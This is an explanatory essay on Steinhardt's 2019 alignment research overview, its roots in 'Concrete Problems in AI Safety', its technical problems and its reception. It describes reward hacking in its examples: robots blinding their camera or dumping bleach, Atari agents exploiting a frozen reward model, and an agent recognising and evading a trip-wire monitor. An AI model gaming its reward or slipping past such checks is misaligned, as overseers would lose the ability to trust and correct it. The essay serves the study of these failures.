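# Jacob Steinhardt's "AI Alignment Research Overview" (2019)

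## From "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the 2019 overview

"AI Alignment Research Overview" is machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's survey of the technical work he thought safe and aligned AI would need. He shared it as a Google Doc in 2019 and included it among the essays on his website. When the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, featured the document, one reader asked whether a more official version was coming. Another commenter did not expect one, and none appeared.

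Steinhardt wrote for people who knew machine learning but had only limited familiarity with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. He hoped they would come away with promising research directions, an understanding of why each might work, and some idea of how to start. In 2016, while at Stanford, he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others, and the overview largely returns to that paper's subject. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, he has since become an associate professor of statistics at UC Berkeley and co-founded the AI research organisation Transluce, which he runs. He has also worked for OpenAI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*.

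Both documents assume some machine-learning vocabulary. Engineers usually train a learning system on examples, called training data, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a web page with the label "about cats", and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its answers fit the labels. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from numerical rewards instead of right answers. The system, which researchers call an agent, tries out actions in an environment such as a video game or a warehouse, and a reward function assigns a number to the results. Training makes the behaviour that earns high numbers more likely, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

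Whoever writes the reward function therefore has a lot of influence over what the agent learns, but good reward functions are hard to write. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute part of this difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task's objective. For example, hardly anyone could write a formula for a tidy office, though most people can recognise one.

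### Accidents and the cleaning robot

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper in June 2016, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to tie the worries to real machine-learning research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) therefore focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of real AI systems. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy, fairness and the economic effects of automation, which they considered important but left to others.

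"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, or could at least ask a person to judge any given case, but asking often isn't practical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few judgements it gets. Sometimes the objective is right but the system learns badly because it has too little data, poorly chosen data, or a model too limited to represent what it needs to. The paper groups five research problems under these headings and illustrates them all with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

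Negative side effects are a way of getting the objective wrong. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a real room that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues instead considered general penalties and described how they can fail. If the designer penalises the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present and initial states, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy. They also considered penalising an agent's empowerment, which measures in bits how much its possible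 actions control its future state. But this can understate the agent's impact, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit.

The other way of getting the objective wrong is reward hacking, where an easy solution satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no messes can shut off its own camera, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In the paper's most useful example, a designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The two go together under ordinary conditions, but once training pushes hard on bleach consumption, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

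Amodei and colleagues thought that such cases had common causes, which made them a research topic rather than a series of careless design mistakes. They named causes such as sensors that show only part of the agent's surroundings, and reward signals computed in physical devices that an agent could tamper with. They also listed about ten partial remedies. One was to plant a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and to stop the system if it exploited it. They added that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

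Scalable oversight deals with an objective that takes too much time or effort to evaluate every time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a dropped mobile phone. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would settle most cases, but the robot can't ask about every object. The designer would like to measure how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but training has to rely on whether the user looks pleased on walking in. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of attempts and has to learn which easily observed signals predict it, and when. It proposed starting with a simple balancing task that reveals the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as well as one that always sees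 it.

The remaining two problems arise during learning. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what works, and some are ruinous. The robot should experiment with mopping techniques without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. This is the problem of safe exploration, which already had a sizable literature. Engineers could often get by with a hard-coded override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them beforehand, which is probably not the case for an agent that runs a power grid.

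Distributional shift occurs when the robot leaves the setting it learned in. Harsh chemicals that suited a factory floor may ruin an office, and a robot that has never encountered a pet may try to wash one with soap. Besides performing poorly in new settings, learning systems are often confident when they are wrong. Some of the paper's authors had seen this in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones without becoming correspondingly less confident.

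In the paper's notation, a model is trained on data with distribution $p_0$ and then used on data with distribution $p^*$. It should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly. A standard correction gives each training example $x$ the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can check with little or no labelled data from the new setting. The estimates also vary widely unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close, so the method is weakest when the two distributions differ greatly, which is when a designer would most want help.

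Olah called all five problems "minor issues today". Three trends were the reason to work on them anyway: reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were growing more complex, and systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that makes a bad transcript does limited harm because a person reads it, but a controller in an industrial plant may do damage before anyone can step in.

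"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately kept extreme scenarios out of its argument. Much of the public debate concerned superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, but the authors held that accidents could be discussed productively without such agents, and that invoking them tended to produce speculation without precision. They distinguished their empirical work from that of a "futurist community" concerned with very advanced AI, in which they placed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They bet that practical work on current systems would be useful against a wide range of risks, near and distant. They made few claims about larger accidents, saying only that the risk was harder to gauge and that a forward-looking approach was prudent.

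"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the problems respectable and gave people experiments to run. But its cleaning-robot examples didn't show which of the proposed fixes, if any, would work for a system much more capable than its designers.

### What the overview set out to do

Steinhardt took up that question in his 2019 overview, which is about powerful AI systems. By this he meant systems that may surpass humans in a broad variety of domains and that probably act on a large scale. He preferred approaches that looked likely to scale to such systems. This rules out approaches like the helicopter's override, which is good engineering for a helicopter but depends on a list of dangers that designers of a far more capable system could not complete.

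Steinhardt calls an AI system aligned if its actions will "move the world towards states that humans want" and away from states they don't want. Because this definition is about results, good intentions are not enough. A system that understands human wishes but is mistaken about the world could still move it in the wrong direction, and Steinhardt counts false beliefs among the possible sources of alignment failure. A year earlier, Leike and colleagues had asked how to build agents that behave in line with the user's intentions. Their question concerns a single user, while Steinhardt's definition refers to humans in general, who disagree about what they want.

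Steinhardt acknowledged that different people want conflicting things and said he would mostly ignore the problem. He did intend to address another ambiguity, over what it means for even one person to want something. The preferences people state, the ones their actions reveal, and the ones they would endorse on reflection can differ. A smoker may wish to quit but keep buying cigarettes, for example. A system that learned only from the purchases would keep supplying tobacco, and in a sense it would be serving a real preference. The definition therefore gives engineers a direction to aim in, but falls well short of a test they could apply to a finished system. Setting aside conflicts between people is a larger omission than his single sentence about it might suggest, since a system that acts on a large scale will affect many people who want incompatible things. It is still a defensible way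 to limit the scope of a survey of technical problems.

The overview has unusually heavy caveats. Steinhardt found that his writing about such a young field sounded either more confident than he was or too hedged to be readable, so he put one warning at the start and stated his views plainly after that. He wrote that some of his judgements about which directions were promising were "likely wrong" and that an hour's conversation with the right person might change his mind. The survey was also not a list of his own interests, was already out of date in places, and left out his recent thinking on the economics of machine learning.

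Steinhardt was just as cautious about his examples. Most of them involve future systems, and he called them speculative, vague and probably incorrect if read as predictions. He said that to give the strongest justification for the research, he would have pointed to existing and near-future systems, which already showed many of the same problems. This brings him closer to the 2016 paper than his subject matter would suggest. He used the imagined scenarios to prompt ideas and to keep attention on solutions that would scale. It is therefore fairer to judge the overview on its claims about which problems matter and which methods will make progress on them than on whether a particular scenario came about.

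### Four kinds of work

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed research problems. Steinhardt's 2019 overview instead divides the work into four categories, only one of which consists mainly of problems of that kind.

That category is technical alignment, which takes up most of the document. It covers conceptual obstacles to alignment, such as misspecified rewards and unfamiliar inputs, and tools for overcoming them, such as ways to produce good training signals for decisions that people find hard to judge.

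Steinhardt treated detecting failures in advance as a separate problem because the list of obstacles might be incomplete. Regardless of progress on the known problems, he wanted ways to probe a system, or even a blueprint for one, and learn whether it was likely to be safe. He offered three examples. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its outputs. Red-teaming deliberately searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail. More modestly, researchers could build up checklists of known failure modes so that each new project need not rediscover them. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of this part highlights neural network visualisation and the datasets that researchers had recently built to stress-test models.

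Methodological understanding means knowing, from practice, how to go about building a system that turns out safe. Steinhardt saw little agreement or first-hand knowledge about this, and even less about which methods would carry over to very powerful systems. As an example, he cited a document by Martin Zinkevich of Google on rules for reliable machine learning. Steinhardt had helped organise a workshop in December 2016 (CSER, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*), where Zinkevich gave an invited talk, *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016). In the workshop's call for papers, Steinhardt (2016, *CfP*) asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible.

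The published guide, Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, is an example of this kind of knowledge. It gives 43 rules, most of them about infrastructure. One is to test the infrastructure separately from the learning. Another is to watch for silent failures, which learning systems are especially prone to because they adjust to bad inputs and keep working fairly well. Google Play, for example, once relied on a data table that nobody had refreshed for six months, a problem that no theory of learning would have revealed. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%.

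Zinkevich's advice on objectives is more directly relevant to alignment. He says teams often do not know their true objective and should start with something simple and measurable, such as whether a user clicked a link. If the number goes up and the team still does not want to launch the product, the objective may need revising. This is a practical engineering answer to the bleach problem, but it depends on people being able to examine the result before release and recognize that it is bad. Neither is guaranteed for the systems Steinhardt was writing about. He was interested in the document's form, a body of advice based on experience, but nobody yet had that experience with powerful AI.

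The last category, system-building, starts from a guess that powerful AI might take a large engineering effort, with 100 or more engineers and upwards of 300,000 lines of code. Someone would then have to work out how to join many components safely, and how to bring the other three kinds of work into a project of that size. Zinkevich gives a small example of how joining components can go wrong. A Google team copied a data pipeline from a feature that showed only fresh posts and used it for another in which older posts still mattered. The copy kept discarding older posts, as it was designed to. System-building is the most speculative part of the overview, and it reads more like a placeholder for a future discipline than a research programme.

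### Thought experiments and tests

The categories reflect a view about how people come to know that an AI system is safe. Machine-learning researchers like to stay close to data, but much of the alignment agenda had come from abstract considerations and thought experiments, which Steinhardt thought his own field undervalued. A typical question is what would happen if a system optimised a given reward function as far as possible, and whether the outcome would be good.

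Anyone who asks this question about the robot rewarded for using bleach will see the flaw in its reward function within a minute, before building a robot or collecting any data. The data would be misleading anyway, because bleach use and cleanliness really are correlated in ordinary use. Steinhardt expected this style of reasoning to remain fruitful for finding large research questions and analysing particular systems.

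Steinhardt was nonetheless uncomfortable relying on abstract reasoning alone. Suppose the designer replaces the bleach reward with an average of five measures of cleanliness. Amodei and colleagues had suggested that combining rewards might make them harder to hack, but noted that some bad behaviour could still raise all of them together. People may not think of such a behaviour, and their failure to do so is only weak evidence that none exists. An agent trained against the five measures may find one quickly. In Steinhardt's account, rigorous testing can give people more confidence that they have solved a problem, and can expose difficulties that nobody had thought to reason about. But tests cover only the systems and situations that someone tried, which is a serious limit when the systems of interest do not exist yet. This is one reason he wanted to keep the abstract reasoning as well.

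Experiments can also guide research and draw interest to a problem where arguments often fail to. Steinhardt's example was adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that an image classifier gives a wrong answer. Having actual instances helped researchers direct their work better and led many more people to care about the problem. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had sought the same benefits for work on reward hacking. It described the existing work as predominantly theoretical and called for experiments that would induce the problem and test possible solutions. One idea was to give agents a "delusion box", which would let them distort their own perceptions so that they appeared to receive high reward, and see which training methods produced agents that didn't use it.

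Steinhardt added trends in deployed systems as a source of evidence. In 2019 it seemed to him that reward hacking was becoming a bigger issue in real products, though he gave no figures. If so, researchers had cases to study, a way to measure whether their remedies worked, and a shared problem to build a community around.

Steinhardt returned to the balance between the two habits of mind in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), where he called them the "Engineering approach" and the "Philosophy approach". In the discussion that followed, he estimated that machine-learning researchers making predictions would by default rely roughly 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy. He favoured something closer to half and half.

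## The technical problems the overview sets out

Steinhardt's goal for technical alignment was an AI system that acts on some specification of human values and copes with errors in that specification and surprises in the world. He thought such a system would probably need to track its uncertainty and take it into account where a mistake could be catastrophic. He divided the work into four problems: out-of-distribution robustness, reward learning, scalable reward generation and acting conservatively. He added a fifth topic, counterfactual reasoning, because it is relevant to several of them.

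### A toy model of how alignment fails

To show how the problems fit together, Steinhardt used the standard model of a rational agent. The agent has beliefs $P$, which give a probability to each way the world might turn out, and a value function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. For every action $a$ open to it, the agent averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability under $P$ if the agent takes $a$. It then picks the action with the highest average:

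$$a_{\text{chosen}} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) had already used the same framework to categorise the field's methods.

Let $P^*$ stand for how the world behaves and $U^*$ for what people actually want. An agent can apply the rule flawlessly and still cause harm if $P$ differs from $P^*$ or $U$ differs from $U^*$. The cleaning robot may have the right values, including a terrible score for injuries, and still run someone over because it wrongly believes that a corridor is empty. A robot that values only bleach consumption has the wrong values, and more accurate beliefs will just help it find more bleach.

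Out-of-distribution robustness is meant to prevent or at least detect errors in $P$. Scalable reward generation is meant to supply accurate information about $U^*$. That information will contain mistakes and will probably be scarce, so reward learning is meant to correct for both problems. Acting conservatively concerns how to choose actions when neither $P$ nor $U$ is fully trustworthy.

A reinforcement-learning system usually doesn't work through this calculation before each action. It chooses actions using a policy $\pi$ learned in training. In this version of the model, $P$ is the distribution of environments in which the system trains, and $P^*$ is the distribution it encounters after deployment. Training looks for a $\pi$ that earns a high average $U$ across $P$, while people care about the average $U^*$ across $P^*$. Steinhardt specified that $P^*$ is "on-policy", meaning it includes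 the situations the system's own behaviour brings about. For example, a trading program that learned from past prices will move prices once it trades in bulk. Designers can't collect a full sample of $P^*$ in advance because it partly depends on a policy they haven't yet deployed.

The model does not cover at least one kind of failure. Training may not find the policy that maximises $U$, for instance because the system explored too little or rewards were too rare to learn from. Leike and colleagues called this the reward-result gap and noted that it can produce unaligned behaviour even when the reward function is correct.

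### Out-of-distribution robustness

This problem continues distributional shift from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". According to the Alignment Newsletter, the overview emphasizes it more than that paper did. Part of the motivation is that very powerful AI would itself change the world, possibly fast, so even representative training data could soon be out of date.

Steinhardt suggested combining two responses. One is transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one setting to another and so works in a wider range of situations. The other is to make the system less certain about unfamiliar inputs, so that it can at least detect where it is likely to do badly.

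Amodei and colleagues had described a simple way to widen a system's range by training it on several distributions, in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will also do well on a new one. One of these researchers had found that this worked for speech recognition. They still wanted stress tests on data substantially different from the training data, since the next setting may not resemble the previous ones.

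The overview also places some work on adversarial examples under this heading. Ordinary training data would almost never include these deliberately altered inputs, so they are unfamiliar in a sense even when a person can't see the alteration. They matter for agents as well as image classifiers, because if a neural network computes the reward, an agent can score highly by producing inputs that the network misjudges. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the agent would have a harder task than most attackers in the research literature, who can feed a model any input they like. The agent would have to bring about the misleading observations through its actions.

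A system may be able to detect unfamiliar inputs even when it can't handle them well. Amodei and colleagues discussed methods for estimating a model's error rate in a new setting without knowing the right answers. If three systems do better than chance and make mistakes independently, the pattern of their disagreements can be used to estimate roughly how often each is wrong. A model could then correctly flag its predictions as bad even if it couldn't make accurate ones in the new setting. The main weakness is the assumption of independence, since systems that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

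Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how well existing methods did at this. They looked at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, to two standard image collections, at five intensities each. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell, as expected, but calibration also got worse because the models' confidence did not fall as fast as their accuracy.

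Temperature scaling, a popular remedy, adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar examples held back from training. Ovadia and colleagues found that it worked well on familiar data but increasingly badly as the data shifted. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best under large shifts, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In another test, models trained to recognise handwritten digits still gave confident answers under most methods when they received images that contained no digits.

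Dan Hendrycks, who summarised the overview for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that researchers had by then made out-of-distribution robustness fairly concrete, and that it mostly needed time and continued effort. Ovadia and colleagues' results support the first claim, because they compared many methods on the same tests and found one that did consistently better. The second claim looks optimistic. Their tests used classifiers and mostly artificial distortions, which are very different from an agent in a changing world, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still described calibration under shift as largely under-studied.

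### Reward learning

Reward learning is a problem because small errors in a reward function can lead to large errors in behaviour. Steinhardt wrote that as a system increases its reward, the results typically improve by human standards for a while and then get worse. This problem follows on from reward hacking in the 2016 list.

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this. Let $x$ be the number of bottles of bleach the cleaning robot uses in a week. The designer rewards the robot for using bleach, so the proxy reward is $x$. The true reward, which nobody has written down, is $6x - x^2$, because some bleach makes the office cleaner but a lot of it ruins the carpets.

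| Bottles used ($x$) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −16 |

Both rewards rise together up to $x = 3$. A designer who had only seen weeks with zero, one or two bottles would find a correlation of 0.99 between bleach and true reward, and would have good statistical grounds for choosing this proxy. After $x = 3$, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. With the same reward function, a robot that can use at most three bottles a week achieves the best possible result, while a more capable one that uses eight does serious damage.

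Leike and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which something similar happened to trained systems playing Atari games. They first trained a model to estimate how good a stretch of play was, then froze it and used its estimates as the reward for a new agent. As training went on, the agent's estimated performance rose while its actual game score plummeted.

The Alignment Newsletter's summary distinguishes two challenges in this part of the overview. The first is learning human values at all. The second is ensuring that an imperfect representation of those values, which will have lost some detail, stays aligned when a system optimises it extremely hard. The bleach calculation is about the second. The summary describes reward learning as still largely "uncharted", despite more conceptual clarity than in 2016.

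There was at least one well-developed idea about how to infer the true reward from a proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava no meaningful score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

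The robot can do better by asking which true rewards would have led Alice to write the function she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represented a reward function by a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the amount of grass it crosses. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ the weights that capture what she wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. Their model of Alice is

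$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the average features of the routes a robot takes in $\tilde{M}$ when it follows $\tilde{w}$. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is therefore how good those routes are by Alice's real standards. The formula makes her more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she was designing for, and $\beta$ sets how reliable a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work back from $\tilde{w}$ to a probability for each possible $w^*$.

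There was no lava in $\tilde{M}$, so the true weight on lava did not affect how well any of Alice's candidate rewards performed there. Her choice is therefore equally good evidence for a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it. The robot ends up confident about dirt and grass but uncertain about lava, and a risk-averse planner will steer it around the lava. In simulated grid worlds, this approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings. The robot that took the reward literally went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the robot using this approach chose a target that both sensors identified.

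Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their method as a way to reduce negative side effects and reward hacking, which ties reward learning to two of the 2016 problems. But Steinhardt hoped that systems would converge on the true reward over time, and the method does only part of this. Alice's robot learns that it doesn't know about lava, but it can't resolve that uncertainty until it gets more information from her. The method also needs a fairly accurate model of how designers make mistakes. If Alice's proxy was bad even for dirt and grass, a robot that assumes a high $\beta$ will be confident about the wrong reward.

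### Scalable reward generation

Machine-learning systems mostly depend on people for their labels and reward functions. Steinhardt expected people to find these hard to supply when powerful systems make decisions on scales far outside human experience, or decisions with subtle but important later consequences. Scalable reward generation is the problem of finding processes that still produce a good reward function in these cases.

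The overview extends the problem of scalable oversight from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to harder cases. The 2016 paper dealt with people having too little time to judge results. In the overview's hardest cases, a person might be unable to tell whether a decision was good, however long they examined it.

Reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, was one of the main options available when Steinhardt wrote. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, for example by saying which of two attempts was better. A separate model learns from this feedback to predict what the user will approve of, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The agent and the reward model are trained at the same time, so when the agent finds a loophole, the user can mark down the odd behaviour and the reward model learns from the correction. The Atari agent exploited a reward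 model that had been frozen and was no longer being corrected.

Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that people can't do themselves. It is plausible for a chess game or a bridge that has to carry a lorry, and less so for a plan whose effects will take decades to appear.

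For tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, they proposed applying the method recursively. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the user first trains simpler assistants for tasks such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracking how the characters develop. With their reports, the user can judge drafts quickly enough to train the novel-writing agent. That agent might then help evaluate a still harder task.

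Whether this works depends on what happens to mistakes. If the plot summariser leaves out a contradiction, the user may reward a novel that contains one, and the novelist will learn that contradictions are acceptable. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow from one level to the next or whether a well-designed process could dampen them. They also warned that if the user forgets to have some aspect of the task checked, the new agent may do anything with it, which would repeat the lava problem one level up.

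Reward modelling also shows how closely the overview's problems are connected. The reward model has to evaluate situations the agent has never encountered, including ones the agent should never enter, so it must itself be robust out of distribution. Because its evaluations will be imperfect, the agent also needs some protection against optimising them too hard.

### Acting conservatively

Steinhardt's fourth problem is how a system should act when it is uncertain. Solving the other problems would produce, at best, a system that can identify where it is uncertain. He listed three options: avoid situations in which the right action is unclear, take actions that reduce the uncertainty, or take actions that are good however the uncertainty resolves. Designers could start such a system with an ambiguous reward function instead of a complete one, and it could ask for clarification as cases came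 up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager tells an office robot to clear out the storeroom. There is a 90% chance that the manager means everything, and a 10% chance that the manager wants only the empty packaging removed and the company's records kept. Throwing everything away is worth 10 on the first reading and −200 on the second. Removing only the packaging is worth 4 either way. The robot can also ask first and then do what the manager meant, but asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

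| Action | Manager means everything | Manager means packaging | Expected value at 10% risk | Expected value at 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw everything away | 10 | −200 | −11 | 9.79 |
| Remove only packaging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask first | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 8.99 |

With the correct probabilities, asking is clearly the best choice. If the robot wrongly puts the chance of the second reading at 0.1%, it calculates an expected value of 9.79 for throwing everything away and 8.99 for asking. It would then choose to throw everything away, although the true expected value of doing so is still −11.

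The robot's estimate doesn't have to be very precise. Asking is the best choice whenever the probability of the second reading is between about 0.5% and 83%, so a robot that guessed 3% or 40% would behave just as well as one that knew the right figure. The robot does damage when it is nearly certain of the wrong reading, and Ovadia and colleagues found a similar error in most methods when they tested them on wholly unfamiliar images. Steinhardt judged that existing uncertainty estimates were inadequate for guiding decisions of this kind. He added that researchers had done little work on how a system should use even good estimates.

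The storeroom is also an easy case because the robot has someone to ask and knows what to ask. Amodei and colleagues had noted that a system may not know which question would help, and may not have time to wait for a reply. Their alternatives included trying a risky procedure on a small scale first and gathering information directly. For example, a robot that can't make out an instruction in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker. The overview suggests that a system switch to a conservative fallback routine when it is uncertain. The routine has to be safe in the situation at hand, and stopping is not always safe.

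Negative side effects and safe exploration, from the 2016 list, are not among the overview's technical problems, but they seem to belong mainly here, judging by their content. One of the 2016 proposals against side effects was to make an agent uncertain about its reward function and have it assume that random changes to its surroundings are more likely to be bad than good. Such an agent would leave the vase alone without an instruction about vases. One proposal for safe exploration was to allow only actions from which a trusted backup policy could recover, so a drone could dive towards the ground as long as the backup could still pull it up. Amodei and colleagues also observed that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them. In Steinhardt's terms, buying the book reduces uncertainty and is safe however the uncertainty resolves.

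The two older problems don't fit completely. A robot may break the vase with full confidence because its reward function gives no weight to vases and it has no reason to doubt that function. Conservative action can't help until reward learning has made the robot uncertain about its reward function.

### Counterfactual reasoning

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if something had been different. Steinhardt thought it was relevant to several of his categories and deserved study in its own right. Amodei and colleagues had proposed it in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a unifying way to look at distributional shift, though it was not one of the paper's five problems. For example, predicting how a speech recogniser would do in a noisy street means working out how its results would have differed if the recordings had been noisy.

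The topic is hard to avoid because, as in the toy model, an agent has to estimate the value of each action before it takes one, but it observes the results only of the actions it takes. Amodei and colleagues described an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type. The larger type draws more clicks, so the system treats those adverts as more popular still. To find out which adverts people prefer, it has to estimate how many clicks each would have received at the same size. Records of past clicks don't settle this, because the system's choice of type size affected them. An agent that should avoid side effects faces a similar question when it compares the state of a room with how the room would have been without the agent.

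One direction in the overview is to generate simulated environments that differ in chosen ways and use them to produce counterfactuals. A developer could run the advertising system in many artificial markets, changing only the type size, and measure the effect directly. The results would be only as reliable as the simulated customers are realistic, and a simulation varies only what its designers thought to vary. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues judged that counterfactual methods needed much more work before they could handle very complex settings.

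## Who used the overview, and the research agendas that followed

The overview wasn't published in a journal or at a conference, and it reached readers mainly through recommendations. A link post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, reproduced its introduction, its account of the four categories and some extracts from the longer sections. The person who posted it was excited that someone had tried to outline all the work alignment needed, and particularly that a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had done so.

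The Alignment Newsletter made the overview its lead item. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who later led a research agenda with Steinhardt, called it a welcome update to the 2016 paper, slightly more concrete and more current. He liked that it covered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as well as reinforcement learning, which had dominated the earlier paper. He was also glad that Steinhardt had not included every capabilities problem that might one day affect safety. He thought model transparency and learning human values still needed groundwork.

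Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, added a one-sentence opinion saying he particularly liked that the connection to AI alignment was much clearer than in the 2016 paper. That difference is to be expected, since Amodei and colleagues had deliberately kept very advanced AI out of their argument and Steinhardt had put it at the centre of his. Both opinions were favourable, but Hendrycks was not a detached reviewer, having co-authored a 2019 paper with Steinhardt on defending models against unforeseen attacks.

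Larks, who wrote yearly reviews of AI safety organisations for donors, recommended the overview in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to readers who already accepted the case for the work and wanted to contribute technically. Each time, Larks explained that the overview covered research from before 2019 and was arranged by topic, while the reviews covered a single year and were arranged by organisation. It was the only technical introduction Larks suggested in 2019. By 2021 it was one of four, and it did not cover the last two years of research. Larks reused much of the introductory text from year to year, so the three recommendations are probably closer to one repeated judgement than to three separate ones.

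Other guides for newcomers listed it too. One compiler noted that Steinhardt gave each problem a definition, a motivation, criteria for a solution, possible lines of research and his own opinion, which would have been useful to someone looking for a project. Effective Thesis' *Human-aligned artificial intelligence*, a guide for students choosing a thesis topic, still included the overview in January 2023.

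The overview is also loosely connected to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, through the newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah. He was a doctoral student there in August 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). This doesn't show that CHAI adopted Steinhardt's priorities, and Effective Thesis lists CHAI and Steinhardt's Berkeley group as separate research groups. One of the main critics of work on robustness was also at CHAI.

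### Critch's case against prioritising robustness

That critic was Andrew Critch, a CHAI research scientist. In May 2020 he and David Krueger published a long report relating 29 research directions to existential risk (CHAI, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*, 2020). That November, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields on how much new contributions to them would help existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction.

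Critch called his scores entirely subjective. Four of the fields correspond roughly to parts of the overview:

| Field | Nearest part of the overview | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | Reward learning | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Acting conservatively | 4/10 | 5/10 |
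| Interpretability | Detecting failures in advance | 8/10 | 6/10 |

Critch gave robustness, the first of the overview's technical problems, the joint lowest score for helpfulness. He gave the highest score to both interpretability and research on holding the makers and users of AI accountable. Ranking Steinhardt's list by these scores would therefore change its order a good deal, but would not rule out everything on it.

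Critch gave the low score because he expected companies to use progress on robustness mostly to deploy more AI sooner. It was also because he thought researchers in the field rarely reflected on the structure of society, which left them collectively blind to the consequences of the technology they were helping to build. He didn't expect a shortage of people working on robustness, because companies need robust systems before they can sell products. He rated the field's neglect at 5/10 for 2015 and predicted it would fall to 1/10 by 2030.

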